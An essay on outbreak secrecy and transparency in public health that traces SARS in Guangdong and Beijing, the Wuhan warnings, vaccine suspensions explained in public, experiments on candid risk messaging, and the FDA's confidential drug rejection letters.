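The earliest known patient, a man in Foshan who had recently cooked chicken, cat and snake, fell ill on November 16, 2002. Investigators identified him only months later, according to *Epidemiologic Clues to SARS Origin in China* (2004), a study of the Guangdong outbreak. In December a chef who had fallen ill in Shenzhen went home to Heyuan, where he infected six health workers. He also infected a doctor who rode with him in the ambulance to Guangzhou, the provincial capital. *The Impacts on Health, Society, and Economy of SARS and H7N9 Outbreaks* (Qiu, Chu and colleagues, 2018) reports that residents of Heyuan were buying up antiviral drugs by early January and that the same thing happened in Zhongshan two weeks later, before officials had told the public anything.

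Chinese law encouraged silence about outbreaks. The political scientist Yanzhong Huang explains in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004) that any outbreak of infectious disease was a state secret until the Ministry of Health, or a body it authorized, announced it. A doctor or journalist who spoke first risked prosecution. A separate law required provinces to publicize epidemics only after the ministry had authorized them to do so. That law also left atypical pneumonia, as doctors then called SARS, off the list of diseases that officials had to report.

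By January 21 some experts had recognized that the disease was quite contagious and had advised telling the public, according to *从“非典”谈突发公共卫生事件信息公开* (Cao, 2003), an article on disclosure in health emergencies by a member of the ministry's staff. Six days later a team from the ministry and the province sent in a report marked "top secret", so only top provincial health officials could open it, and none of them was available for three days. The bulletin that eventually went out to hospitals reached few people because most health workers were on holiday for the Chinese New Year. By Huang's account, the report did not mention signs that the disease was highly contagious, which is odd if Cao is right about what the experts already knew.

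The secrecy kept information from other health professionals as well as the public. Guangdong's health officials could not discuss the report with other provinces or with neighboring Hong Kong. When the first SARS patient in northern China entered a military hospital in Beijing on March 2, the doctors there knew little about the disease.

In Guangdong, new cases peaked at about 55 a day around February 7 and then fell sharply, probably because hospitals had begun to isolate patients and protect staff. Those measures started days before any public announcement, so the province did not need publicity to bring cases down. Still, earlier warnings to hospitals would surely have helped. Health workers made up 24 percent of the Guangdong patients whose occupation is known, and city officials later admitted that some hospitals had lacked protective gear and awareness of the disease.

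### The messages of February 8

On February 8, people in Guangzhou began texting one another about a "deadly flu", and by evening the words "bird flu" and "anthrax" were appearing on local internet sites. Two days later the news reached ProMED, an email network for reports of emerging diseases. In a post titled *Pneumonia*, Cunnion (2003) passed on a message saying that Guangzhou's hospitals had closed and people were dying, and asked whether anyone knew more. According to *Early inklings about SARS* (2003), this was a day before the Chinese ministry told the World Health Organization (WHO) about 305 cases, although Huang says the ministry first informed WHO around February 7.

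The often-repeated estimate of how many people received the text messages is somewhat doubtful. Hoenig, a journalist who wrote from Beijing later that year, put it at 120 million by February 10, citing "some reports". But Guangdong had only 85 million residents, and all of China had about 207 million mobile phones. The figure makes more sense as a count of messages. China's biggest phone company carried 40 billion texts in 2002, or roughly 110 million a day, so the texts about a "deadly flu" would have added about one ordinary day's traffic, spread over three days and mostly in one province. That is still a very large number for a story that no newspaper had printed.

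Officials broke their silence on February 10 with a circular in the local media that advised people to ventilate their rooms, wash their hands and disinfect the air with vinegar fumes. Shoppers emptied pharmacies of antibiotics and flu medicine, and in some cities vinegar sold out too. On February 11 the province reported 305 cases at a press conference, and WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2003) reported five deaths the next day. The Guangzhou City Government's *Two people died in Guangzhou till now* (2003) records the city's own conference, where officials acknowledged more than a hundred local cases and said that patients' condition was under control and there was "no need to panic". They also dismissed talk of a biological attack, plague and an "inexplicable virus attack" as rumor.

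These statements calmed people for a while, but Huang argues that they also made people less careful. On February 18 the chief virologist of China's disease control center, after examining two samples, wrongly announced that the cause was chlamydia, a bacterium. Five days later, after some reporters questioned the government's handling of the outbreak, the provincial propaganda bureau stopped coverage again.

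### Beijing's missing cases

The second blackout lasted through the annual session of the National People's Congress in March, when a new government took office. Early that month, military hospitals in Beijing warned their staff about SARS and told them not to publicize it, to avoid disturbing the meeting. The city government hid the scale of the outbreak from both residents and the party leadership. The army ran 16 of Beijing's 175 hospitals and did not give the Health Ministry their figures until mid-April. During a WHO inspection, hospitals drove at least 31 SARS patients around the city in ambulances and moved another 40 into a hotel.

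In early April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told reporters that China was safe, that SARS was under control, and that Beijing had had 12 cases and 3 deaths. Jiang Yanyong, a 71-year-old retired surgeon at a military hospital, knew from colleagues that one hospital alone had 60 patients, 7 of whom had died. He emailed two television stations to accuse the minister of lying. Neither followed up, but Time magazine published his account on its website on April 9.

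On April 2 the State Council, China's cabinet, declared that SARS was under effective control. Fewsmith, who followed the leadership's statements, notes that on April 13 Premier Wen Jiabao kept that phrase but called the situation "extremely grave". On April 17 the party's top committee warned officials against covering up cases. On April 20 the leadership dismissed Zhang and the mayor of Beijing, Meng Xuenong, and the ministry raised the city's count from 37 confirmed cases to 339. Daily figures began the next day, according to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese journalism. *SARS中的心理恐慌现象分析* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2005), a questionnaire study of panic, reports that Beijing eventually recorded 2,521 cases and 191 deaths.

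Secrecy had kept information from the government itself. Zeng Guang, an epidemiologist whom the State Council put on an expert panel in late April, recalls in Beijing Review's *The Hot Zone* (2013) that the authorities had a true total for Guangdong but none for Beijing, partly because some officials thought the number should stay secret. He asked the city to build a system to collect the figures from every hospital.

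### Who told people, and what they believed

Despite the ban on public discussion, 40.9 percent of urban residents in one survey had heard of the disease through unofficial channels. For *An Investigation on Rumor Spreads in Guangzhou SARS Incident* (2004), Yan and Xu visited households in Guangzhou on March 8 and 9, 2003, and concluded that the rumors had traveled mainly by word of mouth, although later accounts mostly credit text messages. *The rumouring of SARS during the 2003 epidemic in China* (2011), which analyzes rumors reported in major Chinese newspapers, also identifies conversation as the main route, with phones and the internet as newer ones. It found more rumor activity in the regions with more infections, as the formula of importance times ambiguity predicts, though the pattern may partly reflect where editors sent their reporters.

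Yan and Xu's main finding is that the core of the rumors was true but most of the details were false. The records support this.

| Rumor | Verdict | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| A "deadly flu" is spreading in Guangzhou (February) | Partly true | A new and sometimes fatal infection was spreading, but tests had found no influenza virus |
| Guangzhou's hospitals have closed and people are dying (February) | Partly true | Two patients had died there and many hospital staff were ill, but officials reported no closures |
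| Hundreds of people have died (February) | False | Guangdong had counted 5 deaths, and 55 by the end of April |
| The cause is anthrax, plague or a biological attack (February) | False | The cause was a coronavirus, probably from wild animals |
| Vinegar and banlangen, an herbal remedy, prevent the disease (January onward) | Unproven | Nobody had shown that either worked, though officials recommended vinegar fumes |
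| WHO has issued a global warning (March) | True | It had, and the state-controlled media could not report it |
| The health minister is understating Beijing's cases (April) | True | The ministry's own count rose ninefold on April 20 |
| Officials are hiding 400 deaths (May) | Almost certainly false | The final toll for mainland China was 349 |
| Fireworks keep the disease away (May) | False | No evidence supports it |

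People were right that there was a dangerous infectious disease and that officials were hiding it, but wrong about its cause, its scale and how to protect themselves, which were the things they most needed to know. Yan and Xu write that the public tried to guard against the disease but lacked the correct information to do so. Shibutani's account of rumor as a group's working answer fits the true parts of the rumors well, but fits the stories about fireworks less well. *传播的畸变* (Zhou 2003), which used questionnaires and interviews in Beijing, Guangzhou and elsewhere, explains such stories partly by the folk traditions that tellers drew on.

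The Guangzhou officials' blanket denial also covered a claim that was nearly right, because a virus that nobody could yet explain caused the disease. Yan and Xu found that once officials had confirmed the true part of a rumor, it became news, while the false parts either died out or continued as rumor. Yan and Xu also credit the rumors with forcing the authorities to answer in public.

By the end of May 2003, police had arrested 117 people in 17 provinces for spreading SARS rumors, Hoenig reports, citing the state news agency. Official accounts suggest that some had only passed information to friends or colleagues. On May 12, the day Premier Wen Jiabao released new regulations on openness in health emergencies, a Beijing newspaper warned that spreading rumors about SARS could bring up to five years in prison. In practice, "rumor" could mean a claim made without official permission, whether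 or not it was true.

Public trust did not return quickly once the government promised openness. In mid-May, The Washington Times (2003) carried an Associated Press report that many Chinese still believed rumors because they remembered earlier cover-ups. The story of the 400 hidden deaths appeared around then, only weeks after the government had admitted to hiding hundreds of cases. The number was almost certainly wrong, but Huang writes that officials were still adjusting figures to please their superiors.

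### Would an early announcement have caused panic?

Officials had an understandable reason for silence. People who learn of an infection with no known cause or cure may hoard medicine, crowd the hospitals or flee, and those who flee can spread the disease. The government also put economic growth and stability first. ChinaFile's *How the Chinese Spread SARS* quotes a Shanghai doctor as saying of stability that "if a few people's deaths are kept secret, it's worth it".

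Some events seem to support this view. The pharmacies emptied after the circular of February 10. In April thousands of people fled Beijing. Later that month, thousands of residents of a town in Tianjin ransacked a building they believed would house SARS patients, although officials insisted it was only for observing travelers and people who had been near the sick.

The order of events suggests that secrecy did not prevent panic. People rushed to buy drugs in Heyuan and Zhongshan in January, when officials had published nothing, and in Beijing from mid-March, during the second blackout. The official press conferences of February 11 calmed people, at least for a time. The unrest of late April did follow disclosure, but the government was then admitting a ninefold undercount after having just promised that the city was safe, so the unrest does not show how people would have reacted to an early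 warning. Silence did not protect the economy either, since SARS cut China's output for 2003 by an estimated 0.7 percentage points or more.

The 2013 outbreak of H7N9, a new bird flu, offers a rough comparison. It infected 135 people in China and killed 45 of them, a far higher death rate than that of SARS. The government published case reports promptly. Rumors still arose, for instance that pickled peppers and onions could prevent infection, but Qiu and colleagues found no large-scale panic. More than 80 percent of the people in a survey for the national health hotline were satisfied with the government's response, though a government hotline would probably get favorable answers. A more important limit on the comparison is that H7N9 seldom passes from person to person, and people could avoid most of the risk by staying away from live poultry. The outbreak shows that prompt disclosure of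 a deadly new disease need not cause panic, but it can't show what prompt disclosure would have done in Guangzhou.

Hong Kong responded differently to a false rumor. In the spring of 2003, a 14-year-old boy posted a hoax claiming that the territory had become an "infected city". Government Technology's *Text Messages Quell Hong Kong SARS Rumors* describes how the government texted a denial to about 6 million phones. The government could convincingly deny the claim because it was false and the government was already publishing its case numbers.

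Health authorities that warn early have to accept that they will sometimes look foolish, though this is not the harm the Chinese officials feared. *Monitoring the level of government trust, risk perception and intention* tracked Dutch opinion during the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009. At first, the most common reason for distrusting the government's information was that it seemed incomplete or withheld, which 29.9 percent mentioned. In the later surveys, the most common reason was that officials had exaggerated. Trust fell from 77 to 61 percent over the same period.

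### What WHO changed

In early 2004, according to *Outbreak communication* (2005), WHO began looking for evidence-based advice on talking to the public that had also worked in the field. The resulting short *Outbreak communication guidelines* describe the first official announcement as possibly the most important, because it shapes public trust in officials. WHO advises announcing as early as possible, partly because an outbreak is almost impossible to hide and partly because people tend to overestimate a risk when officials withhold information. It acknowledges that early facts may prove wrong and tells officials to say so from the start.

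WHO's guidelines define transparency as communication that is candid, easily understood, complete and accurate, but they allow limits, such as protecting patients' privacy. According to WHO, the public usually tolerates such limits if officials announce them, explain them and can justify them, but trust suffers when limits become an excuse for secrecy. The guidelines also suggest letting prominent critics watch decisions being made, so that the public has to take less on trust. WHO's Rainford later told The Risk Communicator, a newsletter, that a plan promising transparency is of little use to an agency that has not first faced the problem of being transparent. WHO's 2017 guideline on emergency risk communication includes a section on communicating uncertainty.

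Unlike guidelines, the International Health Regulations are binding. The old version covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and relied on governments to report their own outbreaks. The version that WHO's member states adopted in 2005, in force since 2007, covers any event that might become an international emergency and requires governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing one. It also lets WHO act on unofficial reports, such as a ProMED post. WHO must first ask the government concerned for verification, and the government must give an initial reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate and the risk is serious enough, WHO may share what it knows with other countries. WHO still cannot send inspectors in without the government's consent.

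### Wuhan, December 2019 and January 2020

On December 30, 2019, the disease control center in Wuhan warned the city's hospitals about a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases. That day Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department of the Central Hospital of Wuhan, received a laboratory report that pointed to SARS. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the hospital, saw an image of the report and told former classmates in a private chat group that there were seven SARS cases. He then added that the exact type of coronavirus was still uncertain. The police made him sign a statement that his comments were untrue, and Ai's superiors reprimanded her. Li's message was partly true, since the virus was new but closely related to the one that causes SARS. He caught COVID-19 and died on February 7, 2020, and the Wuhan police withdrew their reprimand of Li in March. Nerlich (2020) interpreted such cases as using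 the word "rumor" to suppress factual warnings.

China's reporting had improved by the time COVID-19 emerged. Wuhan's health commission published a notice on December 31, 2019, and WHO picked it up the same day, along with a ProMED post. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for details on January 1 and got them on January 3, past the 24-hour limit but far faster than in 2003. But local officials, who were preparing for their annual congresses as national officials had been in March 2003, kept saying that there were probably no new infections. Chinese officials did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until January 20. Rumors then grew with the epidemic. *COVID-19–Related Rumor Content, Transmission, and Clarification Strategies in China* found that news reports correcting rumors reduced the spread of three of the four it followed.

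In 2024 WHO's member states amended the regulations again, and the changes took effect in September 2025. One change requires countries to be able to address misinformation and disinformation when they communicate about risk. Each government is left to judge what counts as misinformation, as the Wuhan police had done in acting against Li.

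## Vaccine suspensions that were explained in public

Guangdong's officials hid their reasons in 2003, and rumors took the place of an explanation. Vaccine regulators have sometimes restricted a product and published their reasons at once, much as WHO now advises in its outbreak guidance. In July 1999, US health authorities asked manufacturers to take a mercury preservative out of children's vaccines. In March 2021, much of Europe stopped giving AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, and the next month the United States paused Johnson & Johnson's. Rumors followed these decisions too, so secrecy cannot be the only cause of such rumors.

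### Removing a preservative without evidence of harm

Thimerosal is about half mercury by weight. Vaccine makers had used it since the 1930s to kill bacteria, especially in vials that hold several doses. A 1997 law told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review mercury in food and drugs. The agency found that some babies could receive more mercury from vaccines in their first six months than one federal guideline allowed. That guideline covered methylmercury, the form found in fish, whereas thimerosal breaks down into ethylmercury, which the body clears faster.

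The American Academy of Pediatrics and the US Public Health Service announced their response to thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, in a joint statement titled *Thimerosal in Vaccines*, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) printed on July 9, 1999. They reported no evidence that the mercury had harmed any child, and judged the danger of skipping vaccines far greater than the "unknown and probably much smaller risk, if any" of the preservative. But "because any potential risk is of concern", they wanted it out of vaccines as soon as possible. Meanwhile, doctors could delay the first hepatitis B shot from birth to between two and six months if the mother had tested negative for the virus. Babies whose mothers were infected or untested still needed the shot at birth. The Surgeon General also issued a statement, and the CDC answered questions about thimerosal,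 according to *Issue Number 94* (1999), a bulletin for vaccination staff.

The authorities had published the decision and their reasons, but parents could still wonder why the preservative had to be removed in a hurry if it was harmless. The official explanation was precaution, but another possible explanation was that officials knew of some harm and would not admit it. Since authorities are more likely to withdraw something dangerous than something safe, people could reasonably take the removal as some evidence of danger, whatever reasons the authorities gave.

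By 2001 a group of parents had published an article arguing that autism was a form of mercury poisoning. In 2005 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then an environmental lawyer, alleged in a magazine article that government scientists had met in secret to bury data linking thimerosal to autism and other disorders. The meeting did take place in June 2000, when the CDC invited experts to a closed review of early data and asked them to keep the findings secret until a public committee meeting two weeks later. The rumor therefore drew on the part of the process that the public could not see, although the CDC soon presented the data openly.

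In 2004 an Institute of Medicine committee concluded that the research favored rejecting a causal link between thimerosal and autism. Manufacturers had taken thimerosal out of routine vaccines for young children by 2001, except for some flu shots, and autism diagnoses kept rising, although the theory predicted a fall. The rumor persisted, and Kennedy later became US health secretary. Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* recounts that in June 2025 he replaced all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, choosing people who had expressed views about vaccines similar to his. That month the new committee voted against flu vaccines that contain thimerosal, 26 years after the joint statement.

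The statement also caused harm unrelated to autism. About one hospital in ten stopped giving any newborns the hepatitis B vaccine, even those at high risk, and a three-month-old in Michigan whose mother carried the virus died of the infection. The published advice had made an exception for such infants, but it was lost before it reached the maternity ward, much as details dropped out of the retold stories in Allport and Postman's experiments.

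No study can measure how much of the rumor the announcement caused, because the decision applied to the whole country and left no comparison group. Autism diagnoses were rising anyway, and the claim that measles vaccine caused autism was already spreading in Britain. If officials had removed the mercury quietly, parents would probably have found out and had more reason to suspect a cover-up. Still, the case shows that a rumor can last a generation even when officials publish their reasons in full and state the uncertainty.

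### AstraZeneca in Europe

By March 10, 2021, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, had received 30 reports of blood clots among about 5 million people given the AstraZeneca vaccine. The agency opened an investigation the next day. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* lists 17 EU member states that had suspended the vaccine by March 16. Governments called the suspensions a precaution, and WHO recommended that they keep vaccinating. On March 18 the EMA said that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most countries resumed using it within days.

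The EMA had stated, accurately, that vaccinated people had no more clots than the general population, but this covered clots of every kind. The alarming cases were of one unusual kind, in which patients also had a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help clots to form. These cases were so rare that they hardly affected the total. In April the EMA listed the syndrome as a very rare side effect, and 12 of the 28 countries in one later comparison restricted the vaccine in younger people. People who had suspected a real danger were right, though many overestimated it.

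Britain had just left the EU, and the EU was quarreling with AstraZeneca over late deliveries, so some people also concluded that the suspensions were political. The head of Italy's medicines agency lent this view some support when he told a newspaper that his country's suspension had been a political choice. In a YouGov poll of about 8,000 people in seven countries between March 12 and 18, people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy were more likely to call the vaccine unsafe than safe, which they had not been before.

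*The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared vaccine uptake in 19 countries that paused with uptake in 9 that did not. It used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first. The result is the effect of the pause, provided that uptake in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, as it had before March. The pause was associated with 0.52 percentage points fewer adults having a first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine and 1.49 points fewer having both doses, but neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero.

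That is less reassuring than it looks. The p-value for first doses, 0.86, implies a standard error of about three points, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about six points to a gain of about five. People in countries that kept vaccinating saw the same news, which would shrink any difference between the groups. The study also left out Denmark and Norway because they never resumed. In early 2021, most of Europe had more willing people than doses, so a dose that one frightened person refused usually went to someone else. Jain and Lorgelly adjusted for supply, but that adjustment cannot recover refusals that did not reduce the number of doses given.

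*Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* measured people's stated attitudes instead and found that hesitancy rose by 4 percentage points in the week after the suspension, with no sign of an earlier trend that could explain it. Most of the rise was short-lived. The two findings are compatible, since an explained suspension seems to have frightened a modest number of people for a short time while vaccinations continued.

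Denmark, which had the longest suspension, dropped the AstraZeneca vaccine for good in April 2021, explained why, and offered other vaccines instead. By September more than 70 percent of its population had completed a course, one of the highest shares in Europe. Danes already had unusually high trust in their health authorities, though, so other governments could not count on the same result.

### The Johnson & Johnson pause

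On April 13, 2021, the CDC and the FDA recommended pausing use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six recently vaccinated people, all women under 50, developed clots in the veins that drain the brain. Nearly 7 million Americans had received the vaccine. The agencies disclosed the number of cases and the patients' ages, and warned doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients. Keeping the cases confidential could have killed a patient whose doctor didn't know to avoid heparin. After reviewing the cases, the agencies lifted the pause on April 23 and added a warning about the clotting syndrome.

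Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022, *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*) were already surveying American internet users when the pause began, and they added a second survey about it. Two thirds of its respondents had heard of the pause, and a little over 40 percent of those named blood clots as the reason without prompting. So although the reason had been published, fewer than a third of all respondents named it. Only 12 percent of the people who mentioned clots knew that the problem mostly affected women.

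Hesitancy among unvaccinated people was rising by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause. It rose by 0.4 points a day during the pause and leveled off afterward. Salmon and colleagues infer that the pause is unlikely to be a major barrier to vaccination. The share of unvaccinated people who are hesitant can rise even if nobody changes their mind, because willing people get vaccinated and leave the group. Before the pause, 68 of every 100 adults surveyed were unvaccinated, and about 42 of those 68, or 62 percent, were hesitant. During the pause, 64 were unvaccinated. If the four who had left were all willing, 42 of the remaining 64, or 66 percent, would have been hesitant. The survey found 67 percent. These figures are consistent with the pause having put off only a few people, but the calculation is rough because the researchers questioned different people in each period.

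The averages conceal a sharp split by trust. Salmon and colleagues described the pause to respondents and asked how the information affected them.

| Reaction to the information | People who trusted the CDC | People who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Unvaccinated, less willing to get the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine | 22.4% | 63.8% |
| Unvaccinated, more willing to get the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine | 44.4% | 12.7% |
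| More trust in the vaccine safety system | 46.6% | 19.1% |
| Less trust in the vaccine safety system | 13.3% | 51.6% |

The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines use a different technology, and the clotting syndrome was not a known effect of either. People who became wary of them had applied the warning to vaccines that the announcement did not cover. Across all respondents, about 34 percent trusted the safety system more after reading about the pause and 40 percent said it made no difference, which leaves roughly a quarter who trusted it less.

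These answers probably overstate how much people changed their minds. Someone who had never intended to be vaccinated may well tick "less willing". The same problem affects *Stemming the tide of distrust*, which classed 23 percent of its unvaccinated respondents as strongly influenced by the pause. This group also doubted more than others that COVID-19 vaccines worked, but they may have had those doubts already and used the pause to justify them.

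Later cases supported the regulators' decision. By May 2022, when the FDA restricted the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, it had confirmed 60 cases of the syndrome, nine of them fatal. Yet the published warnings did not always reach the people getting the vaccine. In a follow-up survey by Salmon and colleagues, 17.5 percent of the 1,845 respondents who had received it after the pause said nobody had told them about the clots.

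### Vague reassurance against plain facts

None of these cases shows what would have happened if the authorities had been evasive. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) tested this in experiments with representative samples of more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans. The researchers registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose their hypotheses to fit the results. Some participants read vague messages about a vaccine, and others read specific ones that disclosed either favorable or unfavorable facts. The researchers then compared people's willingness to be vaccinated, their trust in the health authorities and their belief in conspiracy theories.

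Specific negative information about vaccines lowered acceptance but raised trust in the authorities. Vague reassurance did not raise acceptance, and it lowered trust and increased endorsement of conspiracy theories. Aarhus University's press release on the work, *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, adds that specific neutral or positive facts increased support for vaccination. It also states that vague communication lowers acceptance, whereas the published abstract reports only that it brings no gain.

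Michael Bang Petersen, the political scientist who led the project, distinguishes people who decline a vaccine because of a disclosed side effect from those who decline because the message sounded evasive. A doctor can discuss with the first group whether the side effect outweighs the benefits, but the second group's suspicion is harder to answer. This is his interpretation, and the reported results do not test whether doctors persuade the first group more often.

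Participants in the experiment read vague reassurances, with no admission that officials knew more than they could share. The results are therefore a limited guide for an authority whose reasons are confidential. Such an authority can still avoid the mistake the experiment identified by saying plainly that it is withholding something instead of offering reassurance in its place.

### Acceptance now or trust later

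An official deciding whether to announce a rare side effect could argue that the findings of Petersen and colleagues prove the case for keeping quiet, because openness about bad news lowered vaccine acceptance. In a pandemic, people who put off vaccination may die within weeks, and trust in the authorities is of little use to them.

Vague reassurance did not raise acceptance, but a specific, favorable message did, so an official would be more tempted to publish the good facts and omit the bad one. That would work only until the omission came out, and it probably would come out, because millions of people are vaccinated and doctors in every country are reporting unusual cases.

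Defenders of openness reply that trust helps with later decisions, such as whether people accept a booster. Suppose, as an invented example, that disclosure lowers acceptance by 3 percentage points in one campaign, and the trust it preserves raises acceptance by 1 point in each later campaign of the same size. It would take three later campaigns to make up the loss. Nobody has measured the later gain. Petersen and colleagues measured trust and acceptance at the same time, so the claim about later campaigns depends on a separate finding that people who trust health authorities are more willing to be vaccinated.

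In a smaller experiment that came closer to the relevant sequence of events, 328 British adults heard a government representative describe a COVID-19 vaccine's effectiveness either with certainty or with the uncertainties included, and then all received conflicting information. The conflicting information did more damage among people who had heard the confident version. This supports the reply, but the sample was small and it all took place in one online study, whereas a government has to deal with the effects of its earlier statements for years.

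Other evidence suggests that openness has little effect on average opinion. The CI Global's *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* summarizes two online experiments by University of Cambridge researchers. In the first, with about 2,100 British participants, detailed information that included trial results did not significantly change people's intentions to get vaccinated or their concern about side effects. LSE's *COVID-19 dashboards have a polarising effect on public trust* (2021) reports an experiment in which detailed COVID-19 data also had no average effect on political trust, but trust rose by 10 percent among people who already trusted the government and fell by 6 percent among those who did not. The Johnson & Johnson survey split in the same direction, so the reply holds best for people who are already trusting.

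A serious challenge to the idea that candor builds trust came in 2026. In 2025 the CDC had changed its text on vaccines and autism. The old version said there was no link, and the new one stressed that nobody had ruled one out. University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an experiment, published in *Science*, in which nearly 3,000 Americans read the old text, the new one or neither. People who read the new text rated vaccines as riskier, were less willing to be vaccinated and trusted the CDC less. They also agreed more with arguments typical of science denial, including conspiracy theories. According to *Nautilus*, the effects did not depend on political affiliation.

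This result is compatible with Petersen and colleagues, even though an agency that admitted doubt lost trust, because the two experiments disclosed different things. Petersen's negative messages gave specific facts about a vaccine's drawbacks, while the CDC's new text played up doubt on a question that a large body of research had largely settled. The Science researchers say they don't oppose openness about uncertainty but think its emphasis should match the evidence. By that standard the 1999 thimerosal statement is a borderline case. Its wording was proportionate, describing the risk as small if it existed at all, but the request to remove the preservative "as soon as possible" gave the doubt more weight.

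Much of the dispute is therefore about how officials describe a risk once they have decided to disclose it. *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions*, by Sudharsanan, Favaretti and colleagues, reports a randomized trial of 8,998 adults in which adding the words "very low risk" to a disclosed side effect raised willingness to be vaccinated by about 3 percentage points. The CI Global summarizes a study of 2,928 British adults in which balanced messages, with benefits, harms and uncertainties side by side, seemed more trustworthy than persuasive ones to people whose prior view was neutral or negative. Officials can therefore regain some of the acceptance they lose by disclosing a risk, without hiding anything, provided that the label is true. For the AstraZeneca vaccine, "very low risk" was a fair description for most older people, but for a healthy 25-year-old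 in a country with few infections it would have left out the comparison with how little that person stood to gain.

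## Drug rejections whose reasons the US regulator kept confidential

For a long time, the FDA published nothing when it refused to approve a new drug. It sent its reasons to the company in what it calls a complete response letter, and the company decided what to tell everyone else. By contrast, the FDA published the number of clotting cases and the patients' ages on the day it recommended pausing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine.

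The FDA sends a complete response letter when it has finished a review and cannot approve the application in its current form. Most letters cite problems with safety, effectiveness or manufacturing, or doubts about whether a generic copy acts in the body as the original does. Some recommend how to fix the problems, and many drugs are approved on a later attempt.

According to the Center for Science in the Public Interest, an American consumer group, the FDA kept its rejection letters secret because publishing one would acknowledge that the company had applied (CSPI, 2026). The agency treated even that fact as confidential, so it believed it would have to change its regulations before it could publish the letters. Companies were free to publish their own. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, must publish its reasons for refusing a drug (Clinical Research News, *The Confidential Reasons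 Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA*, 2015).

In 2010 the FDA's transparency task force proposed publishing the agency's rejection letters, but the agency did not act. Scott Gottlieb, who became commissioner in 2017, supported the idea at his confirmation hearing but later decided against it. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* quotes his explanation that the obstacle was the staff time needed to redact the letters, never industry's objections.

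### What the companies left out

FDA researchers could read the confidential letters, so they could check what companies had told the public about them. In 2015, the medical journal BMJ published *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, a study led by Peter Lurie, then an FDA associate commissioner. The study covered 61 applications that the FDA's drug center had first turned down between August 2008 and June 2013. The researchers split each letter into statements that each described one problem, then looked for the same statements in the company's press release.

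Companies issued no press release about 11 of the 61 rejections, or 18 percent. For another 13, the press release matched nothing in the FDA's letter. So in 24 cases, or 39 percent, a reader of the company's press releases would have learned none of the FDA's reasons.

| In the FDA's letters | Number | Also in the company's press release |
|---|---|---|
| All statements of a problem | 687 | 93 (14%) |
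| Statements about effectiveness | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters calling for a new clinical trial on safety or effectiveness | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting more deaths among treated patients | 7 | 1 (14%) |

The average rejection letter described about 11 problems, and the company reported one or two of them. The overall percentages count minor and serious problems equally, so the last two rows are more informative. Most companies that needed another trial said so, but investors would soon have found out anyway. Of the seven companies whose letters cited extra deaths, only one mentioned them.

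The study's authors worked for the FDA and the letters were still secret, so outsiders could not check the matching. The study also counted only press releases. In *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, the lawyers Karst and Torrente (2015) raised the issue of securities filings, where a company may report things it leaves out of a press release. They also asked which applicants had to report a rejection at all.

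In 2025 the FDA cited the study to support its claim that companies "often misrepresent" its reasons, a harsher description of the results than Lurie's. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2015), Lurie had called the statements in the press releases typically accurate but incomplete. The agency's much-quoted figure, that companies left out 85 percent of its safety and effectiveness concerns, follows from the table, which shows that they disclosed 52 of 341. But the total seems to include concerns from the 11 letters that companies never announced, so the figure doesn't measure only omissions from press releases.

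Companies disclose even less when the public has little reason to expect a decision. The FDA can refuse to begin reviewing an application it considers inadequate. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) found in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* that companies announced only 16 of 103 such refusals and disclosed 35 of the 644 reasons the FDA had given.

### The company explains what the regulator cannot

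A company usually tells investors when the FDA is due to decide on a drug, so a rejection is hard to hide. Once the date passes without an approval, people want to know why, and only the FDA and the company can tell them. The FDA believed it had to keep its reasons confidential, so any explanation had to come from the company, which had the most to lose from giving a full one.

A company could mislead people about a rejection without lying. Suppose the FDA's rejection letter cites a contaminated production line, a weak trial result and extra deaths among treated patients, but the company announces only that the FDA has asked for changes at its factory. The announcement is true, but a shareholder or a patient waiting for the drug would probably conclude that the drug works and will be available once the factory is fixed.

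In Guangzhou, people had no official account of the disease, so they improvised one. Here people had an account from someone who had read the letter, which made it more convincing than a text message about a deadly flu. But the public could not check it, and the FDA could not correct it without confirming that the application existed.

Companies typically kept even mild rejection letters private, so withholding one revealed little about its contents. Contrary to the unraveling argument, investors therefore had little reason to assume the worst of a company that kept its letter private.

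BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* includes an example from Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen. One company kept insisting that it needed more clarity about why the FDA had rejected its drug. Baral later obtained the rejection letter and the minutes of the company's meetings with the agency, which showed that the FDA's position had been clear and consistent throughout. The company never disclosed the reasons to investors. Lurie and his colleagues counted what companies published but did not ask what readers believed, so the evidence that partial accounts produced false beliefs is largely anecdotes like this one.

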